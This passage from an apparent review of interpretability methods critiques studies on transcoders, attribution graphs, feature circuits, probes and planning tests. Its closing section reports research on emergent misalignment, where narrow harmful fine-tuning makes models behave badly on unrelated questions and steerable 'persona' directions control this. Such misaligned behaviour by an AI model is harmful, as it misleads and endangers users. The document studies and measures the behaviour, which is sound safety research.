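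These averages hide large differences between layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained variance was roughly 5–12% in the first few layers but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder distribute its 360 active features freely moved many of them to the middle layers. That lowered the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the overall error from 27.6% to 27.1%. The middle layers are also where Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features, so the dictionary may be weakest where a reader most needs it. (Zhuo and colleagues left out tokens with extremely large activations, so massive activations do not flatter these figures.)

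Running the whole model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is a harder test, because each layer receives the imperfect outputs of the layers before it. With its largest dictionary, the 18-layer replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model answered correctly but with a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

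### Matching the model on one prompt

A substitute whose output differs from the model's this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from the others, and the divisors that the normalisation layers use to rescale activations.

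With these quantities fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum:

input to feature t = sum over earlier nodes s of (strength of s × weight from s to t)

Each term in the sum is an edge of the graph. In their paper on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making such graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain that a single backward pass from a feature gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. The target of a graph can be a token's score, a probe's score or a single feature. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, traces single features in an image generator, such as one for cats' eyes. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step of the generation process, not the whole image.

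On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output score of the original model, because error nodes are defined to add whatever the transcoders miss. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder produces 7, the error node supplies 3. The match would be exact with any dictionary, even one whose features were always zero and whose graph therefore contained no features. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer.

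The replacement can stop matching the MLP when the MLP's inputs change. Suppose an MLP computes 2a + b and the transcoder has learned only the 2a. On a prompt where a and b are both 1, the MLP outputs 3, and so does the replacement, because the error node adds the missing 1. If b changes to 0, the MLP outputs 2, but the replacement still outputs 3 because the error node stays fixed at 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

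Freezing attention loses information that the error nodes don't record. The graph shows what an attention head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the earlier token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues infer from earlier work on small models that a head probably attends to the token that followed "Aunt" last time, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to the later one. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens after "(b)", but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

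### Two scores for what the features explain

To compare features with error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues first compute how much each node influences the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix and I is the identity matrix, then the influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

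The completeness score is the share of the graph's edges that come from features or input tokens instead of error nodes, giving more weight to edges into influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that starts at input tokens. The rest starts at error nodes, which have no inputs of their own.

A chain of three steps shows how the scores differ. Suppose the input tokens feed feature 1, feature 1 feeds feature 2, and feature 2 feeds the output. At each step, 80% of the input comes from the previous step in the chain and 20% comes from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, because 80% of each node's input is accounted for. The replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51, because it counts only the influence that passes through all three steps from the tokens to the output.

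For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these values:

| Dictionary, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries leave almost the same share of each node unexplained, so most of the gap in the replacement score probably comes from path length. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, which are close to the reported replacement scores.

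Shorter paths make a graph easier to read but may also make it less accurate. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the graph built with separate transcoders contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at layer 1. The graph with separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph describes it less faithfully, even though it scores higher.

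Neither score measures the effects of frozen attention or wrong labels, so the "Sally" graph could score well while omitting the mechanism. A low score is more informative. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. They find this unsurprising because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. People checking a model for misuse will often be interested in such prompts.

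### Pruning, grouping and labelling

A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one edge in 500. They count pruned nodes as errors, so the completeness score also measures the loss from pruning. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, it changed as follows:

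| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same two thresholds but first discards all but the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

Even 55 nodes are hard to follow, so a researcher labels the features, merges those with similar roles into groups, and draws a simplified diagram. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem". They also leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines versions of both scores that can measure the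 loss from grouping, because they count only grouped features as explained. Its diagrams typically have 30 to 50 named groups.

Errors in labelling are harder to detect. Arithmetic is an exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text alone. They had taken one feature to mean that a sum ends in 5, but it responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. They expect labelling to be much harder for subjects such as refusal, where no complete list of cases exists. Features can also be narrower than their labels. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but had more specialised features, which makes this problem worse.

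### Errors that build up across layers

A graph describes the replacement model, so its paths need to be tested on the original model. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the sum and others compute its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the graph, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. When they reversed the features for the 9 in 59, Haiku answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

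The intervention in such a test freezes attention and fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, so it almost automatically confirms a direct edge between two features. Only the knock-on effects further along the path could show that the graph is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues also typically choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push features to negative multiples of their original strength to change an answer.

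They tested the graphs more systematically by ablating every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The graphs are therefore fairly good at identifying which features affect which others.

Local replacement models are worse at predicting how a change spreads. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the responses layer by layer. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With that similarity, the error would be 0.36 (1 − 0.8²) even if the replacement's response had the size that minimised it, so the replacement mostly gets the size right and the direction somewhat wrong. Over further layers,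 the direction gradually gets worse and the size can become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the replacement does not.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors than smaller ones, but the direction of their responses was slightly less accurate and the size was further off. A transcoder can therefore reduce the error it is trained to minimise while predicting less accurately how the model responds to a change.

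These results are compatible with the successful interventions, because most of those interventions change whole groups of features and check only whether the effect goes in the expected direction. A graph can support the claim that one group of features promotes another a few layers later, but a claim about the exact effect of a single early feature on the model's last layers would need its own intervention.

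### Sparse feature circuits

Circuits made of dictionary features predate these graphs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built them in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first released in 2024, using SAEs instead of transcoders. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and used existing ones for Gemma-2-2B. They treated the features and the SAE errors as parts of the model, estimated each one's effect on the output with gradients, and kept those above a threshold.

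Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they measured faithfulness. If m is the model's preference for the right answer, then:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means every node has its average value over the dataset. The tasks were versions of subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", for instance, the next verb should agree with "athlete", not "managers".

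Feature circuits with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma preserved more than half of the model's preference, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to preserve half. This count favours the features because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector of unexplained activity, so Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing them from the attention and MLP layers did limited damage, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the faithfulness that any circuit could reach. Much of the circuits' success therefore depended on activity that the dictionary had not explained. The scores cover only the last two thirds of each circuit, because the early layers process particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

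The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were much less faithful than these results suggest. To keep the labelling manageable, they chose a threshold that gave a small circuit with a faithfulness just above 0.2. For agreement across a relative clause, the circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. In both, one path detects the subject's number and promotes matching verbs, while a second carries the number past the end of the clause. This account may be correct for these circuits, but they preserve about a fifth of the model's preference for the right verb. The circuits also include error nodes, which Marks and colleagues could label only by their position or by the features around them.

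### Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to correct classifiers that had learned the wrong concept. They trained linear classifiers on both models' activations to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could succeed by detecting gender alone.

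To remove this cue, they found a circuit for each classifier, inspected its features, and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to a person's profession (55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit). They then retrained the classifier on the same biased data, using activations from the ablated model. The table shows accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score 50%. "Worst group" is the accuracy on the combination of profession and gender that the classifier got wrong most often.

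| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Chosen features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
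| Chosen features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The final classifiers performed almost as well as those trained on balanced data, a strong result for a method that had no examples of male nurses or female professors. Ablating random features had no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Choosing features by hand worked at least as well as choosing them automatically from gender labels in Pythia, but slightly worse in Gemma before retraining.

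The concept bottleneck is the most useful comparison for judging the combination, because it uses concept reading without a circuit. It trains a classifier on how closely each text's activations match a set of concept vectors. The full procedure beat it by 9.8 percentage points in Pythia but only 4.8 in Gemma, the larger model. Without retraining, the Gemma circuit did much worse than the bottleneck. The full procedure also took more effort, because a person had to inspect every feature in the circuit.

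Marks and colleagues set up the gender cue themselves, so the experiment does not test whether someone would notice an unexpected one. The table also omits much easier fixes, such as deleting pronouns and first names from the biographies before training. Because only three of the 46 features in the Gemma circuit remained, the retrained classifier probably recognises professions largely through information outside the circuit. The features were useful for removing gender, but the circuit explains little about how the retrained classifier works.

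### Circuits of neurons

The neurons in these comparisons were a weak baseline. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can do as well as SAE features after two changes.

The first concerns which values count as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, where a projection has mixed its hidden units. Using the hidden units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

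The second change is to use RelP instead of integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between two inputs. RelP substitutes linear approximations for the model's non-linear steps when it computes the gradient, much as Ameisen and colleagues do for their graphs. It needs one backward pass instead of ten, and its estimates were better in almost all settings. The approximation affects only the choice of neurons, because Arora and colleagues tested the finished circuits on the original model.

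On the agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues, about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B gave almost perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. SAE features for the same MLPs did about equally well, but their circuits could include error nodes. Neurons have no such errors because they are part of the model. Arora and colleagues also used neurons to reproduce a published cross-layer transcoder case study, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the state, which is the intermediate step.

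The agreement result covers only the choice between two verb forms in templated sentences. The test also leaves attention intact, because only MLP neurons are candidates for ablation. On general text, Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did much worse than transcoders when all the weakly active ones were set to zero. The results are compatible, since a few hundred neurons can be enough for one task while the model needs many more across all text.

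Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, help explain why neurons and features perform so similarly. In 13 public transcoders, they found that many features are near copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these near copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the largest share in the largest model. They were much rarer in early layers.

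Neuron features also recur between training runs far more often than other features do. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with roughly 9% of the rest. In a dictionary of a million, the figures were 91% and just over 1%. Just over half of the recurring features in the million-feature dictionary were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski go too far in saying that *only* neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. But the difference in recurrence rates is large enough to explain much of the instability that earlier studies found in learned features.

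Transcoders still have an advantage at reading specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase, while for neurons this almost never happened. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as features when they are most active, but harder to interpret over their whole range. A dictionary may therefore add little to finding which parts of an MLP produce a behaviour. It adds more when the researcher needs to know what those parts represent, but the label then depends on features that may not appear in the next training run.

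### Agreement on outputs and agreement on mechanism

Some replacements agree closely with the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map per layer to correct the result. They compared the modified model with the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability. The corrected neurons had a lower divergence than the transcoders, although they reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately.

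Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison was uneven because they trained the linear map partly to reduce the KL divergence, while transcoders normally learn only to reproduce MLP outputs. A map trained this way could also learn to compensate for missing computation.

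The ranking also depends on the measure. Transcoders did better than the corrected neurons on reconstruction but worse on KL divergence. On the replacement score, uncorrected neurons did worse than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders but no worse than the TopK transcoders. A single fidelity score therefore can't establish how much of the model a circuit reproduces.

Even perfect agreement on all three would not show that the circuit uses the same mechanism as the model. If toxicity and swearing always coincided in the transcoder's training data, a feature for swearing could perfectly reproduce the output of an MLP that responds to toxicity. The graph would then show swearing as the cause, and neither score would fall, because no error node would be needed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with zero error on its training text might still compute a different function from the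 MLP. Agreement on outputs also would not show that a reader of the graph could predict the model's answers to new prompts.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the claim that a replacement can substitute for part of a network from the stronger claim that it explains the computation. The stronger claim also requires evidence about how the model and its replacement respond to the same change.

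Shabalin and Piotrowski made one such comparison for small changes. They used the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates each input of an MLP to each of its outputs. Two functions can have the same output on a prompt but different slopes there, so this test can detect differences that error nodes hide. Most of the agreement between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP's came from the neuron features. In the late layers, the most active neurons, without any learned correction, matched the MLP's slopes at least as well as the full transcoder did.

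## Case studies in which one method checks another

A fidelity score compares a circuit with the model it copies. A second method can add a different kind of check because it may fail for different reasons. The strongest evidence for combining concept reading with mechanism analysis would come from two methods with little in common reaching the same account, or from one method exposing a mistake that the other could not catch. Studies from 2025 and 2026 include some examples of both, as well as cases where the methods agree but are less independent than they appear.

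### Tracing what makes a probe fire

Palit and colleagues combine the two approaches directly by using concept-targeted attribution to trace a probe's score. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

Each probe direction is a difference between two averages, taken at the last token of the text:

w = mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples (scaled to length 1)

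For toxicity, the positive examples are abusive sentences and the negative examples are polite rewrites of them. The graph traces the score at the belief point, the layer where the average score on positive examples rises most steeply, provided that the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak. This layer is used because later layers may only retain what an earlier layer computed. In Gemma, the belief point is layer 22 of 26 for toxicity (90% accuracy) and layer 14 for truthfulness (88% accuracy).

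For 50 prompts per concept, Palit and colleagues built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token. They sorted the features into three sets: those only in the probe graph, those only in the next-token graph, and those in both. They then ablated each set in turn. Each cell below gives Gemma's probe score after the ablation, followed by the share of prompts where the next token changed.

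| Concept (original score) | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (102.5) | 41.3; 0% | 101.8; 100% | 36.5; 38% |
| Sentiment (28.3) | −12.1; 0% | 28.7; 100% | 0.6; 30% |
| Reasoning (−21.4) | −16.4; 0% | −20.9; 92% | −11.2; 17% |
| Truthfulness (41.9) | 29.8; 25% | 41.8; 100% | 2.9; 67% |

Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity score by 60% without changing any output tokens. Removing about 347 output-only features changed the output token every time but barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable circuits to represent a concept and to produce output.

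The pattern is weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed the token in a quarter of cases, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. The reasoning result is harder to interpret because the score was negative on every test prompt and moved only 24% of the way to zero.

Results for Llama were mixed. Its toxicity score fell from 0.43 to −0.10 with no change of token. Its truthfulness probe was right only 55% of the time, and removing that probe's roughly 11 exclusive features had almost no effect. The sentiment score went from −0.47 to 2.40, which reversed its sign and made its magnitude about five times as large, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude.

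### What the ablations test

Much of this pattern follows from the way Palit and colleagues chose the features. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three features a, b and c all have strength 1, and:

probe score = 3a + 2c
token score = 3b + 2c

Feature a appears only in the probe's graph, b only in the output's graph, and c in both. Removing a lowers the probe score from 5 to 2 and leaves the token score at 5. Removing b does the reverse. These ablations confirm that the graphs correctly identify which features feed each target, which is useful because replacement models can be inaccurate at predicting the effects of a change. The ablations aren't evidence that the features represent toxicity, because removing the main contributors to the score along any direction, even a random one, should change that score.

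The probe's position also contributes, because features in later layers can change the token but not the probe's score. This matters most for truthfulness in Llama, where the probe is at layer 1 and about 359 features appear only in the output's graph. Most of these features are presumably in later layers, so removing them could not have affected the score.

The overlap between the graphs was not guaranteed, and it is evidence against two separate circuits. For every concept except sentiment, the shared features in Gemma accounted for more of the score than the probe-only features did. A more accurate description is that the two targets overlap substantially and each also draws on features of its own.

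An unchanged token suggests the model did not need the probe-only features to choose that token. In the harassment sentence, the model might predict "removed" because someone filed a report, whatever the quoted message says. If so, the experiment leaves open whether the model uses its representation of toxicity for anything. A better test would be to ask the model whether the message is abusive and see whether removing the same features changes its answer. Palit and colleagues recorded only whether the most likely token changed, so they would also have missed smaller shifts in probability. They suggest that their method could suppress a harmful concept internally without disrupting the model's general behaviour. But if removing features changes no output, it may not prevent harmful output either.

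Palit and colleagues do not report results for a probe with a random direction, a probe trained on shuffled labels, or an ablation of random features. A random direction would show how far a score falls when it measures no concept. Removing several hundred random features from the same layers would show how often removing that many changes the next token, regardless of which features they are. Shou and Guan's weekday placebo is a control of this kind.

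Palit and colleagues' claim that the four concepts are separate in the model itself is also weak. They base it on a largest cosine similarity of 0.069, measured after subtracting from each direction its components along the previous ones. This subtraction makes any set of directions orthogonal. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, but subtracting the shared part from the second leaves (0, 0.6), which has a similarity of zero with the first. Only the similarities before the subtraction could support the claim.

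### What the graphs reveal about the probes

Palit and colleagues' toxicity probe could rely on keywords, because each abusive sentence is paired with a polite rewrite that removes the abusive words, and those words are exactly what separates the two classes. They argue that the probe cannot rely on keywords because both sentences in a pair have the same topic, but sharing a topic does not control for word choice.

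Their own graphs suggest that the probe does rely on them. Two features in the first layer dominate the results. One responds to expletives and slurs, and the other to insults about intelligence. When either is present, the predicted score shifts by more than 17 points. A simple regression given only which features were present on a prompt predicted the probe's score with a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer and 0.86 at layer 10.

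In this case mechanism analysis corrects concept reading. The 90% accuracy on held-out pairs could not have exposed the problem, because those pairs differ in the same way as the training pairs. The reasoning probe, which Palit and colleagues trained to separate multi-step questions from single-fact questions, has a similar weakness. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-step questions and no single-fact questions, and it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so the probe may partly detect how a question is phrased.

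The correction is only as reliable as the feature labels, which are inconsistent. The first-layer feature for expletives and slurs also appears on 87 of 100 film reviews, with nearly the same strength on positive and negative ones, and in that case Palit and colleagues describe it as marking the style of film reviews. In different parts of the paper, they describe another feature as responding to academic institutions, French text and encyclopaedic statements. Confirming that the toxicity probe detects vocabulary would still require running it on hostile messages without abusive words.

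### Predicting a probe's accuracy from its graph

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They computed 35 measures of shape, such as how much of the influence is concentrated in a few nodes, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each combination of concept and layer. A model made of many small decision trees predicted the accuracy on held-out combinations with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer.

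That baseline did badly partly because some concepts are easier to detect than others at every layer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted each concept's average accuracy, the correlation was 0.59 for the layer alone and 0.93 for the graph measures. The graphs still add information, but less than the first comparison suggests.

The held-out combinations were also similar to those in the training set. From the early middle layers onwards, graphs for the same prompt at adjacent layers share about 90% of their features. When the test set contained layer 15 for toxicity, the training set usually contained layers 14 and 16, so the model could predict accuracy by interpolating. Palit and colleagues shuffled the accuracies 200 times and never obtained a comparable correlation, which rules out chance but not interpolation.

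Withholding a whole concept is a stricter test. In Gemma, the predictions for sentiment and reasoning remained highly accurate, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. In Llama, the correlations ranged from −0.74 to 0.48, so the graph of a good probe for one concept did not reliably predict the graph of a good probe for another.

Even where the prediction works, its use is limited. Palit and colleagues propose graph shape as a way to tell without a probe whether a layer represents a concept, but the graph needs a probe as its target. Anyone with enough labelled data to train the probe can measure its accuracy directly. They also compare the accuracies of a statistically corrected direction with graphs of the uncorrected one.

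### Planning tests that a circuit could fail

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines planning in advance. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word later and to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should lead the model to write "an" rather than "a".

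The study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All usually produced "a" when it was correct. Only the largest reliably produced "an", and the two smallest never did. Attribution graphs for the task contained features for the planned noun, which fed into features that promote the correct article.

The study automatically selected features that were active on the last word of the prompt and that either promote the planned noun or have that noun in at least five of their ten strongest example texts. Because this rule selects features by their relation to the noun, and the test concerns the article, the features could have failed the test. The ablations in concept-targeted attribution, by contrast, used features chosen for their influence on the score being tested.

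The features passed the test, since setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random active features by five did not help. A feature for "accountant" might also have promoted "an" directly. But when the study repeated the changes with all other features held fixed, the effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features. The evidence covers mainly "an", because the interventions hardly affected "a". The study suggests that models need a plan mostly when they have to override their usual choice.

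Two other tasks gave negative results. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", the models had few features for the planned noun and the interventions had little effect. Rhyming couplets met only the first condition. Lindsey and colleagues had reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word early and writes the line to fit it. In Qwen-3, the study suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

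To test whether the model had prepared for the new rhyme, the study removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under the changed rhyme. If the model had prepared, it should have completed the latter version with the new rhyme more often. It succeeded about equally often with both. A probe would probably have detected the rhyme here, and a researcher who relied on the probe might have reported planning.

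The study also reports a probe result and an intervention result that directly conflict. Dong and colleagues had trained probes to predict features of text that a model had not yet written, and treated the probes' success as evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* repeated one of these experiments. The model read the first sentence of a children's story and an instruction to add a sentence with a new animal. A probe predicted from the last token of the prompt which of four animals would appear. In Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) was 0.6 to 0.7.

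The study then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change. The model may choose the animal later, by attending to the first sentence again. If so, the probe might have succeeded because some settings make some animals more likely. The result shows that the probe had not located a plan, but it doesn't rule out planning, because a plan spread over several tokens could remain after the activations at one token were replaced.

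This is a strong example of one method correcting another. The probe and the patch used the same kind of prompt and the same token position, but the patch replaced the whole activation, so an error in the probe's direction or in a dictionary could not have affected it.

### Feature labels tested by intervention

Mechanism analysis can reduce the kind of labeling inconsistency seen in the toxicity features. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) label transcoder features from their connections as well as their activations. Their first method uses the weights to list words that ought to activate a feature, then runs each word through the model and discards those that don't activate it. For features that respond to particular words regardless of context, they report that the resulting labels are at least as good as those from existing methods.

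Their second method is for features that depend on context, which may be active on one word because of other words. It traces the feature back through the attention heads and shows a labelling model only the words that contributed. In one example, this showed that a feature responds to mentions of things the text has already named. Both methods take their features from a transcoder, so although they can correct a label, they cannot recover a concept that the transcoder missed.

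Another way to check labels is to predict what an intervention on the labelled features will do. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, did this for two-step facts in Gemma-2-2B. (The "probes" in the title are test prompts, not classifiers.) For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their method measures the activity of each feature in the graph on four or five related prompts, then groups and names the features by where they are active. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is", but across the test prompts it was active just before "capital", so its label became "say capital".

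If the labels are right, suppressing the groups for one state and amplifying those for another should change the capital the model gives. Birardi and Paulo compared the labelled groups with an equal number of random features from the same layers over 44,596 interventions.

| Subject | Pairs tested | Labelled groups redirect the answer | Random features redirect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
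| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

To test whether the labelled groups worked simply because they contained influential features, Birardi and Paulo also chose features by their influence in the graph, ignoring the labels. This redirected only 4.2% of answers for state capitals. In a smaller comparison on 49 states, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the groups labelled by people 38 times.

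The test checks the labels against a different kind of evidence, because the labels come from observing activations on one set of prompts and the test measures what the model writes on another. The success rates are generous, though, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt did. For the random features, they also searched for a strength and kept the best result from three random sets, which gave a similar but smaller advantage. The difference in attempts is too small to explain a gap like the one for state capitals, but a single intervention chosen in advance would succeed less often. Some of the groups also promote the target answer directly, so the results support the labels better than they support the claim that the model first finds the state and then its capital.

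### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is one behaviour that researchers have studied with several methods. It occurs when training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used SAEs to compare a model's features before and after harmful training. It picked out the features that had changed most and found that steering with some of them increased or reduced the misaligned behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2025) instead took differences between average activations and reported that models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Chen and colleagues obtained "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations after instructions to be evil with those after instructions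 to be kind.

These methods differ in how they find a direction and partly in their data, yet all led to the conclusion that a few directions control the behaviour. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement between a probe and a patch that use the same vector. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* acknowledges that it helped to know the bad behaviour beforehand, and the other two studies had the same advantage.

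Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that one part of this agreement does not generalise. The datasets behind the high similarities were all framed as requests for advice. Li and colleagues also extracted directions from models trained on other formats, including the same content rewritten as code.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
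|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

Two directions with low similarity may still have similar effects, so Li and colleagues also tested the directions by ablating them. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model significantly increased it. This rules out a single direction whose removal would reduce misalignment in every such model. The results are still consistent with the narrower causal claim that each model has a direction that controls its own misalignment.

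The high similarities were therefore partly due to shared format. The earlier comparison had varied the topic of the harmful data but not its form, so another dataset of the same form would have strengthened the agreement without exposing the problem.

Li and colleagues' alternative explanation has less causal support, because their result predicts where misalignment will appear but doesn't identify what produces it. They measured how far each test prompt lies from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. This distance predicted how badly the trained model would behave, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. But they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 before correlating, which removes much of the noise, and reported the best layer for each combination.

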